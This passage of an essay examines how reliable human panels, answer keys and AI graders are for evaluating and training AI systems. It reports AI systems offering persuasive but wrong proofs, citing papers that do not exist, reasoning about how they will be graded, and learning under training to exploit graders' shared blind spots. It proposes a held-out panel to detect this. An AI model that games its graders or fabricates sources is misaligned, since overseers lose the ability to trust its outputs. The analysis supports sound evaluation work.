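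Organisers can restore some of the choice by letting graders say they are unsure. Dekoninck and colleagues did this, and their judges marked fewer than 3% of proofs as uncertain. That looks too low, since pairs of judges disagreed on nearly 10% of the proofs they both graded. Some judges must have been too confident in some of their verdicts.

### Too many outputs for a dozen people

One combined forecast of whether a treaty will pass is enough for everyone who wants to know, but AI systems produce a new answer for every user, and each answer has to be graded separately.

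Grading 100,000 outputs three times each, at ten minutes per verdict, would take 50,000 hours. Twelve people each working 1,600 hours a year would need more than two and a half years, and the system they were grading would no longer be in use by then.

A small panel can still measure how good a system is, because it only has to grade a sample of the outputs. Twelve people could grade 1,000 randomly chosen outputs in about a week, and if the true error rate is 10%, the rate in the sample will usually be within two percentage points of it. For training, a developer may want a verdict on every output, which is more than a small panel can grade. Ordinary graders or an AI grader then have to do most of the grading, while the panel checks how far to trust them.

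### Confident graders in discussion

If three graders are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. If two of them always defer to the most confident one, who is no more accurate, the panel is right only 90% of the time and makes more than three times as many errors. GJP limited this kind of damage by having separate teams, but the three graders on a panel all share one discussion.

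*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides evidence on how discussion affects graders. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, whose discussion the researcher had not heard.

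| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues stress the rise from 53% to 68%, but that compares everyone before discussion with only the most confident people afterward. Across all preferences, agreement between the separate pairs fell slightly. If discussion had mainly corrected careless mistakes, the pairs should have moved closer together. Partners may have persuaded each other of things the other pair did not believe. But the samples are small, with only 65 to 76 strongly confident preferences at each stage, and none of the changes is large enough to rule out chance.

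Checkable answers offer some protection against deference, because a grader who says that a proof is wrong can be asked to show the error. Deference does the most damage when a grader confidently says that a proof is fine, since there is no specific error for the others to check. Recording everyone's verdict before the discussion takes almost no effort and shows later who changed their mind and whether they were right to.

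### Answers optimized to please graders

Forecasters' preferences don't decide whether a president stays in office, but AI systems often learn from the people who grade them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a system's outputs, and the developer trains the system to produce outputs that would score well. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists human raters' ability to recognise good performance as one of the method's strong assumptions. Developers don't always report evidence for this assumption. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most of the methods sections gave no figures for how often raters agreed.

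AI systems write persuasive wrong answers. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which tested AI systems on research-level proofs, the systems almost never declined to answer, offering convincing but incorrect proofs instead. Human graders found fundamental misunderstandings of mathematical concepts in 10% of the solutions. The experts in QEDBENCH encountered references to plausible-sounding research papers that did not exist. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", meaning written reasoning by a model about how it will be graded or rewarded.

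The mathematicians caught the errors they describe, so their reports don't show how often graders are fooled, or whether training on graders' verdicts made the answers more persuasive. To show that training had this effect, an experiment would have to compare graders' mistakes on the same system's answers before and after training.

Most of the answers a careful grader passes can be wrong if right answers are rare. One such grader might pass 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If half of a system's answers are right, about 90% of those that pass are right. On problems so hard that only 2% of answers are right, that figure falls to 16%, and a developer who rewards every pass will mostly reward convincing mistakes. If three such graders miss errors independently, requiring a majority to approve raises the figure to 42%, and requiring all three raises it to 95%.

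A panel of three graders may not stay reliable for long when a model is trained on its grades. Wrong answers earn a reward only when all three graders miss the error, so training favours answers that exploit the blind spots they share. The model can learn the individual weaknesses of a small, fixed panel more easily than those of a large crowd that changes every week, but the crowd's common misconceptions are just as easy to exploit.

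This difference undermines a panel's track record more than any other, because the record shows how well people graded answers that had not yet adapted to them. To detect this adaptation, a developer can keep a second small panel whose verdicts are never used in training. If the first panel passes more and more answers and the second doesn't, the system has adapted to the first.

### Faulty answer keys

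Forecasting questions sometimes resolve badly because of their wording, but everyone can see whether a president left office. Answer keys are less dependable. Ansari and colleagues looked at cases in which an AI system had apparently got a physics problem wrong, and sorted them by who had really made the mistake:

| Benchmark | Faulty question or key | Right answer marked wrong | AI system's mistake |
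|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | not known | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | not known | 2 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

The AI system was at fault in only 19 of 308 cases. Crude grading software caused most of the cases in the middle column. For example, PHYBench's grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key listed the equivalent √6P/18. After the physicists removed flawed questions and fixed the grading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47% to 79%.

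On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions where all of GPT-5.6-Sol's attempts had been marked wrong. Wrong answer keys are more common among those questions, so these figures are not error rates for whole benchmarks. The selection also excludes questions where the model gave a wrong answer that matched a wrong key.

HLE-Physics is part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions that are supposed to be checkable. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole set, accepted 668 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143. They could not settle the other 689, more than a quarter of the set, because the reviewers disagreed or lacked the expertise.

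Ordinary benchmarks do better, but not uniformly. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an audit of 15 Arabic question sets that removed 5.3% of 69,168 items. The share removed ranged from 0.6% in a set about culture to 18.2% in a medical one. Software that generates answer keys can repeat the same error across many items. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines a tax benchmark whose key-generating program ignored an instruction that one line could not fall below zero. Restoring the rule changed 27 of 300 answers.

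Wrong answer keys do the most harm in the test that selects graders. Suppose a 100-item test has five wrong keys, each reflecting a common misconception. A grader who answers 90 items correctly, including those five, is marked wrong on the five and scores 85. A grader who answers 75 correctly but shares the five misconceptions scores 80. The wrong keys shrink the gap from 15 points to five, which luck can easily reverse on a test of this length.

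Rechecking any key that good graders reject is sensible, but they are often wrong to reject it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports on cybersecurity questions where at least half of the AI models tested chose the same "wrong" answer. An AI verifier with access to authoritative sources checked about 1,000 of them and found the key wrong in 24% and right in 65%. On harder medical questions the models did better. In *From Small to Large* (2026), all twelve models missed 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight agreed on one other answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 faulted the question or its key in 59 of the 94, even after a second AI reviewer had tried to defend the key. (No clinician had yet reviewed these decisions.)

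Automatic warning signs help but can't replace people. The signs in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) caught two to four of nine flaws that experts had found. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), an expert guided by such signs found 16 invalid questions that an earlier clean-up had missed. Faulty answer keys are therefore a reason to spend more on the test, and a few specialists are best placed to repair it.

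### Judgments that never resolve

Some judgments cannot be checked against a known correct answer. The proposals in TASTE concern questions such as how to anticipate attacks by a deceptive AI system that nobody has built yet, and no experiment available today would show which proposal is better.

Baig and colleagues turned the researchers' scores into a benchmark by keeping pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence after discussion. This left 92 pairs. The "correct" answer to each is that researcher's preference. They estimate that other researchers match it 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where one other person had scored both proposals. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time.

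Chance is 50%, and the margin of error is about ten points either way. If all 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested had been guessing independently, the best would have reached 60% about two times in five. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, which is harder to attribute to luck. General ability did not obviously help, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, both among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

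A good record on TASTE would show that someone agrees with experienced researchers, but it can't show that the person is right. Someone who correctly sees the merit of an unfashionable proposal loses a point and doesn't get it back, even if later events support their judgment. In the 2022 tournament on existential risks, superforecasters and experts agreed that AI was unlikely to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Both groups would have scored well on agreement, but the outcome went against their forecasts.

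The researchers' recorded discussions, in which an AI model sorted the causes of disagreement, suggest that experiments could not resolve all of it. Misreading, confusing text, unclear instructions and ignorance of earlier work accounted for 37%, and more care could fix most of that. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would work on future systems, and experiments may eventually settle those. In 21% of cases the researchers weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which no experiment will settle. One reader in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, too little for a considered opinion.

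Judgments about research can be checked when the research produces results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts fixed research problems and scored how well they designed experiments and learned from them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best expert attempts to reach the same results, though the uncertainty was wide. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI proposals based on the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. This comparison has a definite outcome, but it measures what a field chose to work on, which may not be what it should have worked on.

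The argument for a small tested panel fails for judgments like those in TASTE, because nobody can identify the few best judges. A larger and more varied group is safer, and anyone who relies on it should see how its members' judgments are divided.

### AI systems as graders

AI graders can handle volumes that no human panel could, and they can be accurate on average while making many mistakes on single items. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares an AI grader of olympiad proofs with human experts. Across 170 internal models, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.87, which is good enough for tracking progress because errors on individual proofs partly cancel in a model's total. But the grader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and marked down correct solutions that took an unusual route, and the paper recommends using it alongside people.

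The AI grader in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* scored 10.8% of solutions more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. It sometimes gave too much credit to sophisticated arguments that never established a condition they needed, so persuasive mistakes are a problem for AI graders too. Its error rate was highest, at 28.9%, on solutions by o3, the model it was built on, and was at most 23.3% on solutions by the other models. This grader dates from 2025, and current models are presumably better at checking proofs. But in TASTE, which had newer models judge proposals, swapping the order of two proposals moved some models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

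AI can also be used to help a panel without giving it a vote. Partway through their project, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing judges an AI-written summary of possible problems in each proof. The judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. To check whether the judges had started copying the AI, the researchers compared how often their verdicts matched the AI's before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This is reassuring about bias, but it doesn't prove that the judges became more accurate.

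When answers can be checked, an AI grader can grade most of them and pass the ones it grades with the least confidence to humans, as in Jain and colleagues' study. A small human panel should also check a random sample of the rest, or it would never see the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. Using a grader built on a different model from the one that wrote the answers also helps.
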